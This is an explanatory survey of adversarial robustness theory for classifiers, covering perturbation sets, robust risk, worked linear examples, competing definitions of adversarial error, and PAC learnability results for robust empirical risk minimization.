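# Perturbation sets and robust loss: how classifier robustness is defined, measured and learned

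## Perturbation sets, robust loss and robust risk

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as spam or not spam to an email, or one of ten digits to a scanned image. Research on adversarial robustness asks how classifiers behave when someone deliberately alters the input, usually by too little to change what a person would call it. Even very simple models can fail drastically. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%. They then shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down depending on its weight, to push the model toward the wrong digit. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read such images easily. Ordinary test error doesn't measure this weakness,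 so researchers also use the robust loss, which counts an input as a failure if any permitted alteration of it makes the classifier mislabel it.

The problem is older than deep learning. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who incurs a penalty for each message feature changed. Soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly and showed how to learn enough about a linear filter to get past it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to this work and object to the common practice of dating it from 2014, when deep networks for images became the main subject. The turn to images began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* searched for the smallest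 change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They found a hardly visible change for every image they tried and named the results "adversarial examples". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote training against such changes as a single worst-case optimization problem, a form long used in robust optimization and dating back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

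### The definitions

Learning theory starts from a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its correct label. Most of the theory uses two labels, +1 and −1. Nobody knows D. The learner sees only a sample S of n independent draws from it. For a classifier h, the standard loss on (x, y) is 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise, and the standard risk is the average of that loss over D, which is the probability of a mistake on a fresh example:

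R(h; D) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ]

The standard training error, R(h; S), is the same average over the n examples in the sample.

Robustness adds one ingredient. For each input x, fix a perturbation set U(x), the set of altered versions of x on which the classifier must still give x's label. The robust loss on (x, y) is 1 if h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. One bad z is enough, however rare such points are inside the set, and a thousand bad ones cost no more than one. Averaging over the distribution gives the robust risk, and averaging over the sample gives the robust training error:

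R_U(h; D) = Pr[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ]

R_U(h; S) = (1/n) × (number of examples i for which some z in U(x_i) has h(z) ≠ y_i)

Robust accuracy is one minus robust risk. The pair (x, y) is still drawn from D, and the adversary acts only at test time, knowing the trained classifier. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, stress that the training sample is clean, which distinguishes this problem from learning on data that an attacker has corrupted. Here h(z) is always compared with y, the label of the original input, though some researchers instead compare it with h(x) or with the correct label of z.

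### What goes into U(x)

The definition works for any choice of sets. These are common ones, for an input with p coordinates:

| Perturbation set | Members of U(x) |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball of radius r | every z that differs from x by at most r in each coordinate |
| ℓ2 ball of radius r | every z within straight-line distance r of x |
| Bit flips | every string that differs from x in at most k of its p bits |
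| Finite list | k specific altered versions of x |
| Rotations | x turned through any angle up to a limit |

The ℓ∞ ball is the usual choice for images because it lets every pixel change a little. Its corners lie at straight-line distance r√p from x, which is 28r for a 28-by-28 image (p = 784), so robustness over an ℓ2 ball of the same radius is a much weaker requirement. Bit flips give a finite set, which a computer can check in full. With 784 black-or-white pixels and at most two flips, U(x) has 307,721 members. A ball of real-valued images can't be enumerated this way. The rotations of an image form a curve in the space of images, and a turn of a few degrees can change many pixels by a large amount, so robustness inside a small ball implies little about robustness to rotation.

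Montasser and colleagues require only that the perturbation set U(x) be nonempty. In applications, the set is limited by what the attacker has to preserve. Malware, for example, has to keep working, so the attackers Biggio and Roli describe add instructions that never execute. In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary alters spam but not legitimate mail, so the perturbation set depends on the label as well as the input.

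### How robust risk relates to standard risk

If U(x) = {x} for every x, the only point to check is x itself, so robust risk equals standard risk. Standard learning is therefore a special case of robust learning, so any lower bound on the amount of data standard learning needs also applies to a robust guarantee that holds for every U.

For a fixed classifier, robust risk never falls as the perturbation sets grow. A point z that fools h inside the smaller set is still present in the larger one. With balls, this means that robust risk is a nondecreasing function of r. (It need not hold across training runs, since training against a larger radius can produce a different h.)

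When x belongs to U(x), as it does for every ball, robust risk splits into two parts:

R_U(h; D) = R(h; D) + Pr[ h(x) = y and some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ]

This follows from considering two cases. If h is wrong at x, the robust loss is 1 because x itself belongs to U(x). If h is right at x, the robust loss is 1 exactly when h mislabels some other member of U(x). The two cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the second term the boundary error, because a correctly classified x with a mislabeled z nearby must lie close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) uses the same split and treats the boundary term as a margin added around the ordinary error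 region. The split depends on x belonging to U(x). If U(x) held only a shifted copy of x, a classifier could be wrong at x and right at the copy, and its robust risk could be lower than its standard risk.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which different classifiers minimize standard risk and robust risk. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the correct label alternates between − and + on consecutive stretches of length r, and U(x) contains every point within r of x. A classifier that always gives the correct label has standard risk 0. But every x is within r of a point with the opposite label, so the classifier's robust risk is 1, all of it boundary error. A classifier that always answers + has standard risk 1/2, no boundary error, and robust risk 1/2, which is the best possible here. The example is deliberately extreme, since U(x) contains points whose correct label differs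 from y, and at those points accuracy requires one label while robustness requires the other. Zhang and colleagues based a training method, TRADES, on the decomposition of robust risk into standard risk and boundary error. It replaces each term with a smooth substitute and lets the user set the weight between them.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

For most classifiers the robust loss is hard to compute, because U(x) is infinite. Linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ ball are an exception. Let h(x) be the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of weights. The margin y(w·x) is positive when h is right, and a margin of zero counts as an error. Now add to x a change η whose coordinates are all between −r and r. The margin becomes

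y(w·x) + y(w₁η₁ + … + w_pη_p)

Each term y·w_j·η_j is at least −r|w_j|, and it reaches that value when η_j has size r and the sign opposite to y·w_j. The coordinates move independently, so the adversary can reach all the minima at once. Hence

worst margin = y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_p|

A search over infinitely many points has become one subtraction. Take w = (2, 1), so that ‖w‖₁ = 3, and four examples:

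| x | y | Margin | Worst margin, r = 0.1 | Worst margin, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| (0.5, −0.4) | + | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| (−1, 0) | − | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| (−0.2, 0.1) | + | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Error | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |

The classifier gets the last point wrong even without a perturbation, so the standard error is 1/4. At r = 0.3, the adversary can also move the second point from (0.5, −0.4) to (0.2, −0.7), where w·x = 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and the predicted label flips. The robust error is then 2/4, the sum of the standard error of 1/4 and a boundary error of 1/4. At r = 0.1, the adversary can't flip the second point's predicted label, so the robust error is 1/4.

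Each correctly classified point has a critical radius, equal to its margin divided by ‖w‖₁. The critical radii of the three correct points are 1, 0.2 and 2/3, so as r grows, the robust error jumps to 2/4 at r = 0.2, 3/4 at r = 2/3 and 1 at r = 1. A robust error figure is therefore hard to interpret without its radius.

The amount subtracted from the margin also depends on the shape of the set. For an ℓ2 ball it is r‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w, here √5 or about 2.24. At r = 0.25, the second point has a margin of about 0.04 under the ℓ2 ball and −0.15 under the ℓ∞ ball. For a ball in any other norm, the amount subtracted is r times the dual norm of w. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) studies robust learning in this general setting.

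The formula also accounts for the 3s and 7s. If the weights have average size m, the adversary can lower the margin by r·m·p. Doubling the number of pixels doubles this reduction, even though each pixel changes by no more than before. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this that a linear model with many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples, without any exotic nonlinearity.

### Two generalization gaps

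A learner can measure errors only on its sample, but its goal is low error on fresh examples. The standard generalization gap, R(h; D) − R(h; S), is the standard risk minus the standard training error. The robust generalization gap is R_U(h; D) − R_U(h; S), and neither gap bounds the other.

In a construction from Montasser and colleagues, the standard gap is zero while the robust gap is large. Take 1,000 inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap, all with the correct label +, and let D be uniform over them. For every subset B of these inputs, the class contains a classifier that predicts + everywhere except at one point in U(x), other than x itself, for each x in B. Every classifier in the class is right on all 1,000 unaltered inputs, so every standard gap is zero and standard loss cannot be used to tell which classifiers are robust. Now suppose the learner receives 100 training examples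 and returns the classifier whose B consists of all the inputs not among them. Its robust training error is 0 and its robust risk is at least 0.9.

The robust gap can also be smaller than the standard gap. Suppose the inputs come from a continuous distribution, and h is right at exactly the n training inputs and wrong everywhere else. The standard training error is 0 and the standard risk is 1, so the standard gap is as large as possible. But a ball of any positive radius around a training input contains points that h misclassifies, so the robust training error and the robust risk are both 1, and the robust gap is 0. A small robust gap therefore indicates low robust risk only when the robust training error is also small.

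Trained networks show the first pattern. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network to resist ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes. The network fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%, so the standard gap was at most 13 points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same method gave about 90% robust accuracy with little gap. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite similar robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, 96% in training and 47% in testing. All these robust accuracies were measured with particular attacks, and a stronger attack could only lower them.

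### Learning with a guarantee

The formal question is how many examples a learner needs before it can promise low risk. The standard framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". Fix a class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones, a target error ε and an allowed failure probability δ. The robust version asks for a learner that, for every distribution D, outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier ĥ with

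R_U(ĥ; D) ≤ (lowest robust risk in H) + ε

The sample complexity is the smallest n for which some learner meets this guarantee. The guarantee is distribution-free because the same n must work for every D. Replacing robust risk with standard risk gives ordinary PAC learning.

This is the agnostic setting, which assumes nothing about how good the best member of H is. In the realizable setting, some member of H has zero robust risk, and the learner must achieve robust risk below ε. Realizability is a stronger assumption here than in standard learning. In the example with alternating labels, some classifier has zero standard risk, but no classifier in any class H has zero robust risk.

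A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any function. For example, the majority vote of three linear classifiers is usually not linear, so a learner for the linear class that returns such a vote is improper. It must still perform nearly as well as the best linear classifier.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d measures the size of H. It is the largest number of points that members of H can label in every possible way. For example, thresholds on a line answer + to the right of some cutoff and − to the left. They can give a single point either label, but with two points, no threshold labels the left one + and the right one −, so d = 1. Some robust learning bounds also use the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers for which suitable points produce every possible pattern of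 answers. It can be exponentially larger than d, up to 2^(d+1) − 1.

In standard learning, a class H is PAC learnable if and only if d is finite, and a proper learner that chooses the member of H with the lowest training error is enough (Montasser, 2023, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*). Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, give the optimal classical sample sizes, up to constant factors, as (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring the constants, that is roughly 1,300 examples in the realizable setting and 130,000 in the agnostic one.

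The simple rule works because of uniform convergence. With enough data, training error is close to true risk for all members of H simultaneously, so the member that looks best on the sample is nearly the best in fact. The natural robust counterpart is robust empirical risk minimization, or RERM:

choose h in H to minimize R_U(h; S)

If robust training errors also converge uniformly, RERM succeeds by the same argument. But a finite d guarantees uniform convergence only for the standard loss, which depends on h at the sampled points. Because the robust loss depends on h throughout U(x), two members of H can agree on every sampled point and still have different robust losses.

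### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

For neural networks nobody can carry out RERM exactly. Zhang and colleagues point out that minimizing the 0-or-1 loss is NP-hard in general even at r = 0, and that loss also gives gradient methods nothing to follow, since it is flat almost everywhere. Adversarial training replaces it with a smooth loss L, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, applied to a sample, the problem for a network with parameters θ is

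minimize over θ the average over i of [ maximum over z in U(x_i) of L(θ; z, y_i) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the altered input on which the current network does worst. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the network so that even this input has low loss. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of examples, the program takes a few gradient steps on the inputs to raise the loss, pulling them back into U(x) whenever they leave it, and then takes one gradient step on θ to lower the loss at the altered inputs.

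A low inner maximum would guarantee a low robust loss. If the network mislabels z, some wrong label has at least as much probability as y, so y has probability at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69. The robust loss on an example is therefore at most the inner maximum divided by ln 2. But a network's loss is not a concave function of its input, so the search may not find the worst z, and the loss that training reduces may be lower than the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that the search does nearly as well as any gradient-based attack could, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

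In the linear case the difficulty disappears, because the worst z is known. Adversarial training of logistic regression with an offset b minimizes the average of

ln(1 + exp( r‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b) ))

This resembles adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to discourage large weights. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty here is inside the loss, so it fades once an example has a comfortable margin, whereas an ordinary penalty keeps pushing the weights toward zero however good the fit.

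Hanneke and Shaeiri call RERM a formalization of adversarial training, and most of the theory is about RERM. Its theorems assume a learner that finds the true worst case for every example and the true minimum over the class. Better optimization therefore cannot fix the failures proved for RERM, and the positive results apply to a trained network only to the extent that its training comes close to both optima.

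## Three definitions of an adversarial error and why they disagree

Robust loss compares h(z), the answer on an altered input, with the original label y, but researchers have also used two other comparisons, sometimes under the same name. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted them into a taxonomy. It assumes a true labeling function c that gives every input its correct label, so that y = c(x). An altered input then counts as an error if h(z) differs from the prediction on x, from the true label of x, or from the true label of z:

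Prediction-change risk = Pr[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x) ]

Corrupted-instance risk = Pr[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x) ]

Error-region risk = Pr[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z) ]

Corrupted-instance risk is the robust risk defined above. Diochnos and colleagues classify the early work of Szegedy and colleagues as using the prediction-change definition, and the training framework of Mądry and colleagues as using the corrupted-instance definition. When U(x) is a ball, some authors call corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball" risk, because h must give every point in the ball the same label, c(x). They call error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball" risk, because h must match c at every point in the ball.

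### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues identify two conditions that together make all three risks equal if they hold for all the data. Initial correctness, h(x) = c(x), makes prediction-change and corrupted-instance risk equal. Truth proximity, c(z) = c(x) for every z in U(x), makes corrupted-instance and error-region risk equal. Truth proximity is plausible for invisible changes to photographs. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, notes that the boats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are well separated, whereas a few strokes can turn an MNIST 3 into an 8.

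Without these conditions the three numbers can be far apart. Diochnos and colleagues compared them on monotone conjunctions, functions of a bit string that answer 1 exactly when every bit in some chosen set is 1. Suppose the strings are uniformly random, c requires only bits 1 and 2 to be 1, and h requires bits 1 to 20. Direct calculation gives:

| Definition | Risk with at most one flip | Average flips needed for an error |
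|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 0.00002 | 10 |
| Corrupted instance | 0.25 | 7.75 |
| Error region | 0.75 | 1 |

The classifier h almost always answers 0, and changing that answer takes about ten flips. By the first row, h looks very robust. But the true label is 1 whenever bits 1 and 2 are both 1, and on three quarters of all strings, at most one flip is needed to make both bits 1 while h still answers 0. Hypotheses that are too long occur in practice. FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm for this class, starts with all p bits and drops a bit only when an example labeled 1 has a 0 there. If the true conjunction is long, examples labeled 1 are rare, and the algorithm keeps far too many bits.

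### What each definition gets wrong

Prediction-change risk does not depend on the true labels. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a prediction-change risk of 0 at any radius, even if it is wrong half the time, so the measure is useful only alongside standard risk.

Corrupted-instance risk can penalize a correct classifier. A parity function outputs 1 if the number of ones among its relevant bits is odd, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. If h = c and r = 1, every input x has a neighbor that h labels differently from c(x), so the true function has robust risk 1 under every distribution. A constant classifier has robust risk 1/2 under the uniform distribution. A learner that minimizes robust risk would therefore choose the constant classifier over the true function, as in the example with alternating labels on an interval.

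Monotone conjunctions show the same effect in a milder form. For a conjunction of k bits under the uniform distribution, if an adversary can flip one bit, the true function has robust risk (k + 1)/2^k and the classifier that always answers 0 has robust risk 1/2^k. With k = 3, these are 1/2 and 1/8.

Error-region risk avoids this problem because the true function c has no errors. As the radius grows to cover the whole space, minimizing robust risk leads to a constant classifier, while minimizing error-region risk leads to c. But error-region risk depends on the true labels of altered inputs, and a training sample contains only c(x_i), not c(z) for the altered versions z of x_i. The learner therefore cannot compute its training error under this definition. If labels are random, the function c may not exist. Robust loss depends only on the pair (x, y), so it extends to the agnostic setting.

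Diochnos and colleagues also describe a hybrid definition by Suggala and colleagues, which counts z as an error only if h(z) differs from both c(x) and c(z). With two labels, it ignores every z whose true label has changed. Under this definition the true function has no adversarial errors, but the learner again needs to know c(z).

Diochnos and colleagues recommend error-region risk as the default. Gourdeau says the choice depends on the problem, because robust risk suits data with a wide margin between the classes, while error-region risk suits data with much of its probability near the true boundary.

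### One flipped bit defeats distribution-free learning

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) studied learning under error-region risk in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. Inputs are strings of p bits, U(x) contains every string within r flips of x, and some function c in a known class labels the data. The learner may be improper and has unlimited computing time, but the number of examples must be at most polynomial in p, 1/ε and 1/δ. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, unless the class is trivial, no learner can achieve low error-region risk within that limit for every distribution, even with r = 1. A trivial class has either one function or two that differ on every input, so a single example is enough to identify the true one.

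Their simplest example uses two functions that each copy a single bit, c₁(x) = x₁ and c₂(x) = x₂. The first two bits always agree in the data, so c₁ and c₂ give every example the same label, and no amount of data reveals which is the true function. This doesn't matter for standard risk, because either function is right on every input that occurs. But flipping either of those bits makes c₁ and c₂ disagree.

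When p = 2, the data contain only 00, with label 0, and 11, with label 1. The strings 01 and 10 are each one bit flip from both data points. Their correct labels are 0 and 1 if c₁ is true, and 1 and 0 if c₂ is true. Any h that differs from the true function on either string has error-region risk 1, so a learner can do no better than guess between c₁ and c₂. If c₁ and c₂ are equally likely to be true, the average risk is at least 1/2.

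The journal version of *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) gives the full general proof, which doesn't need bits that always agree. Any nontrivial class contains two functions that agree on one string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, at some step we move from a string z* where the functions agree to a neighbor where they disagree. The proof then uses a distribution in which each bit that matters to either function matches z* with probability 1 − η, for a very small η. Nearly all the data then match z* on those bits, so nearly every test input is one flip from a disagreement.

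With 20 such bits, η = one in a million and 10,000 examples, the chance that every example matches z* on all 20 bits is about 82%. If they all match, the labels don't show which function is true. Wherever the two functions disagree, any h is wrong about one of them, so the learner's average risk is at least about 0.41 for at least one of the functions. More data would eventually distinguish them, but for any polynomial sample size there is an η small enough to prevent this.

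These distributions are contrived, as Gourdeau herself points out. If one feature duplicates another, an input in which the two copies differ may not represent anything, so it seems unfair to demand a correct label for it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all distributions, but one may still be possible for reasonable distributions.

### The threshold for monotone conjunctions

Gourdeau and colleagues therefore turned to log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor α. Parity functions then become easy to learn with low error-region risk. Under the uniform distribution, which has α = 1, two parity functions with different relevant bits disagree on half of all strings, so a learner that outputs a parity function with standard risk below 1/2 has found the relevant bits exactly. That function has error-region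 risk 0 for every r, although its robust risk is 1.

Monotone conjunctions are harder. Under the uniform distribution, a learner with polynomially many examples can succeed if r is at most a constant times log p, but not if r grows faster than log p.

The negative half uses two conjunctions with no bits in common, each of length 2r. A random string satisfies each one with probability 2^(−2r), so both will probably label every string in a moderate sample 0. At least half of all strings have r or more ones among the 2r bits of the second conjunction. For these strings, flipping at most r bits satisfies the second conjunction without changing any bits of the first, and the two then disagree. If r = 10 and the sample has 100,000 examples, there is an 83% chance that both conjunctions label every example 0, yet an adversary can force a disagreement on about half of all test inputs.

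*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) turned this argument into an explicit bound. For any constant κ < 2 and large enough p, the learner needs at least 2^(κr) examples, whereas standard learning of conjunctions needs a number proportional to p. At r = log₂ p, 2^(2r) equals p², which is still polynomial in p. With p = 1,024, that is about a million, but at r = (log₂ p)² = 100, 2^(2r) is about 10^60.

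The positive half uses the standard algorithm with a larger sample. If the true conjunction is short, with at most a constant times log p bits, examples labeled 1 are common enough for the algorithm to find it exactly. If it is longer, a typical string has too many zeros among the conjunction's bits for the adversary to flip them all. For instance, a random string has about 100 zeros among the bits of a 200-bit conjunction, and ten flips can remove only ten of them. The true label therefore stays 0 throughout nearly every ball. The learned conjunction also stays 0 there, because it contains all the true bits and so can output 1 only where the true label is 1.

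The 2022 paper extends the positive result to decision lists, chains of if-then rules in which each rule tests at most k bits. The guaranteed sample size is polynomial only in a formal sense, because the exponent of 1/ε is, up to a constant factor, 8^k(1 + α)^(2k²), which is 16,384 for k = 2 under the uniform distribution.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether extra information helps the learner depends on its kind. If the learner can ask for the true labels of chosen points near the training inputs, learning conjunctions under the uniform distribution still takes a total number of examples and queries that is exponential in r. The second kind of information comes from an oracle that checks whether h agrees with c throughout a ball around a training input and, if not, returns a point where they disagree. When the ball's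 radius equals r, classes such as conjunctions can be learned under every distribution. When it is smaller than r, learning under every distribution remains impossible for a wide variety of classes, whatever the sample size. Gourdeau and colleagues see such an oracle as an idealized form of adversarial training. Implementing it would require a source of true labels for altered inputs, whereas ordinary adversarial training reuses the original label y.

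### Why this does not contradict the positive theorems

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, under robust loss, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable for every distribution and every perturbation set U. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that almost no class is learnable for every distribution against an adversary who flips a single bit. The two results are compatible because they use different losses and make different assumptions about the best classifier.

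With robust loss, the required label throughout U(x_i) is y_i, which the learner knows from the training example. The learner can therefore add altered copies of x_i to the sample with that label, which Gourdeau and colleagues call inflating the sample. With error-region loss, the required label at z is c(z), which the learner doesn't know.

The meaning of "realizable" also depends on the definition. For robust loss, it means that some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, which rules out any distribution where the perturbation sets of differently labeled inputs overlap. For error-region risk, it means only that c belongs to the class, so c may change label next to every data point.

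The two single-bit functions illustrate both differences. With data 00 and 11 and one flip allowed, 01 belongs to both perturbation sets but would need label 0 as a perturbation of 00 and label 1 as a perturbation of 11. No classifier can therefore have zero robust risk, so the realizable theorem doesn't apply. The agnostic theorem applies, but it only guarantees a robust risk within ε of the best in the class. Since c₁ and c₂ both have robust risk 1, every classifier satisfies this guarantee.

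The distance from the inputs to a change in the true label connects the two sets of results. If c is constant on U(x) for every x in the data, then c has zero robust risk and the two risks are equal for any h, so a learner that succeeds for robust loss also succeeds for error-region loss. Every hard case above violates this condition because, for at least one of the two candidate functions, a large share of the inputs are within r flips of a change in the true label.

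## Proofs that minimizing robust training error can fail

Choosing the classifier with the lowest training error is enough for standard learning. Montasser and colleagues proved that the robust version of this rule, RERM, can fail, and that so can every other rule that picks a classifier from H, even when H has VC dimension 1 and contains a classifier with zero robust risk.

### What the standard argument needs

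RERM succeeds if robust training errors converge uniformly, as standard training errors do when the VC dimension d is finite. Whether they converge depends on how many patterns of errors the class can produce on a sample. If a class produces all 2^n possible patterns on n examples for every n, some of its members are right on every training example and wrong on nearly everything else, so their training errors do not reflect their risks. A class of VC dimension 1 produces at most n + 1 patterns of standard errors, which is 101 on 100 examples instead of about 10^30. For general d, the number grows roughly like n^d. The chance that a given classifier's training error is far from its risk shrinks exponentially with n, which outweighs this polynomial growth, so on a large enough sample all members have training errors close to their risks with high probability.

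The argument depends on the number of error patterns H can produce, whereas its VC dimension d is based on the number of labelings. For standard loss the two numbers are equal, because once the correct labels are fixed, each labeling corresponds to exactly one pattern of errors. For robust loss they can differ. The robust loss class contains, for each h in H, the function that maps (x, y) to the robust loss of h. Let d_U be the VC dimension of this class, the largest number of examples on which members of H can produce every pattern of robust losses. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) states the classical theorem in a form that covers this case. Minimizing training error succeeds with about (d_U + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting, up to logarithmic factors, and (d_U + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. The remaining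 question is whether d_U is finite whenever d is.

### A class with d = 1 and every pattern of robust losses

It does not, as a construction by Montasser and colleagues shows. The smallest case has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both with label + and with disjoint perturbation sets. Choose two points a₁ and c₁ in U(x₁) and two points b₂ and c₂ in U(x₂), all different from x₁ and x₂. The class has four classifiers, each of which answers + everywhere except at its own private points:

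| Classifier | Answers − only at | Robust loss on x₁ | Robust loss on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | no point | 0 | 0 |
| h₁₀ | a₁ | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | b₂ | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | c₁ and c₂ | 1 | 1 |

The robust losses take all four patterns, so d_U = 2. But the VC dimension is 1, because no pair of points gets all four labelings. If a classifier labels both points −, it is the only one that labels either point −, since no two classifiers share a private point. No classifier then labels the first point − and the second +.

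The points must be private because if h₁₁ reused a₁ and b₂, the four classifiers would label that pair in all four ways, and d would also be 2.

The same construction works for m inputs with disjoint perturbation sets. For each of the 2^m subsets B of the inputs, we add a classifier h_B that outputs − at one point in the perturbation set of each input in B and + everywhere else, with no two classifiers sharing a − point. The robust loss of h_B is 1 on the inputs in B and 0 on the others, so d_U = m, while d is still 1 by the same argument. Each input belongs to half of the subsets, so its perturbation set must contain 2^(m−1) of these − points, or 524,288 when m = 20. A ball of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points, so d_U can be as large as we like.

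### Why every proper learner fails

A proper learner can still succeed on this class, because the class contains the classifier that answers + everywhere. A learner that always returned that classifier would have zero robust risk on these inputs. The earlier example with 1,000 inputs had the same limitation, since it showed only that some minimizers of robust training error are bad. Montasser and colleagues therefore remove the best classifiers. For a sample of size n, they take 3n inputs and keep only those h_B for which B has exactly n members. Every remaining classifier is robust on 2n of the inputs and fails on the other n.

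They then choose 2n of the 3n inputs and let D be uniform over them, all with label +. The class still contains a perfect classifier for D, the h_B where B is the set of n inputs left out. To find it, the learner must identify those n inputs, but n examples contain at most half of the 2n inputs that D includes.

Suppose the learner has seen n different inputs. Of the 2n others, half occur under D and half never do, and the learner cannot tell from the data which are which. It does best to place all n of its failures among these unseen inputs. On average, n/2 of them fall on inputs that do occur, each with probability 1/(2n), so the robust risk averages 1/4. Repeats in the sample raise the risk. With n = 100, a sample typically contains only about 79 different inputs. Then 121 of the 221 unseen inputs occur under D, and the average robust risk is about 27%.

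These averages are over a random choice of the 2n inputs, so for any learner there is at least one D under which the average robust risk is at least 1/4. Risk is at most 1, so if the learner's risk exceeds 1/8 with probability q, its average is at most q + (1 − q)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7. So for every n there is a class of VC dimension 1 such that, for any proper learner given n examples, some D makes its robust risk exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. (Members of this class fail on at most half of D, so the bound of 1 on risk can be replaced by 1/2, which raises the probability to 1/3.) Standard learning is trivial on the same class, because every member labels every unaltered input correctly.

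A proper learner can still learn the class built for n = 100 if it gets more data. On average, about 1,200 examples are enough to include all 200 inputs that occur and so reveal the 100 that never do. To build one class for which every sample size is too small, Montasser and colleagues join the classes for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each on its own group of 3n inputs, with all perturbation sets disjoint. Each classifier labels every unaltered input in the other groups −, so its robust loss there is 1 and a learner gains nothing by using a classifier from another group. The joined class still has VC dimension 1. For example, two inputs from different groups never both get +, because every classifier gives − on at least one of the groups. For any proper learner and any sample size n, some distribution on the group built for n makes the learner fail.

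Each distribution in this proof covers finitely many inputs, and RERM succeeds on a given distribution once it has seen all of that distribution's inputs. But the number of examples it needs has no upper bound across distributions, so RERM has no distribution-free guarantee.

The theorem applies to every rule that returns a member of H, including rules that minimize a smooth substitute for the robust loss. Functions outside H can avoid the failure it proves. For example, a majority vote of any three classifiers from one group predicts + everywhere in that group's perturbation sets, because no two of them err at the same point.

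The class is artificial, and in 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting family of neural networks has such a gap between proper and improper learning. Trained networks do have large robust generalization gaps, and Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, presents the theorem as a counterpart to them. But a network's score varies continuously with its input, so its errors fill small regions rather than isolated points, and the theorem doesn't establish that the same mechanism causes these gaps.

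### Conditions under which minimization works

RERM is safe whenever d_U is finite, and one way to ensure this is to limit the number of perturbations. Suppose U(x) never has more than k members. The robust losses on n examples then depend only on a classifier's answers at no more than nk points, which a class of VC dimension 1 can label in at most nk + 1 ways. The class can therefore produce all 2^n patterns of robust loss only if 2^n ≤ nk + 1. For k = 1,000, this inequality fails for every n ≥ 14, so d_U is at most 13. For k = 1,000,000, d_U is at most 24.

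For general d, the same counting argument shows that d_U is at most a constant times d log k. Montasser credits Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour with the resulting guarantee that a single run of RERM is enough, with about (d log k)/ε examples in the realizable setting. The bound known in 2019 grew slightly faster than k, and Montasser and colleagues had asked whether a proper learner could do better. They had also noted that proper learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of log k, because the counterexample on m inputs needs only about 2^(m−1) perturbations of each input.

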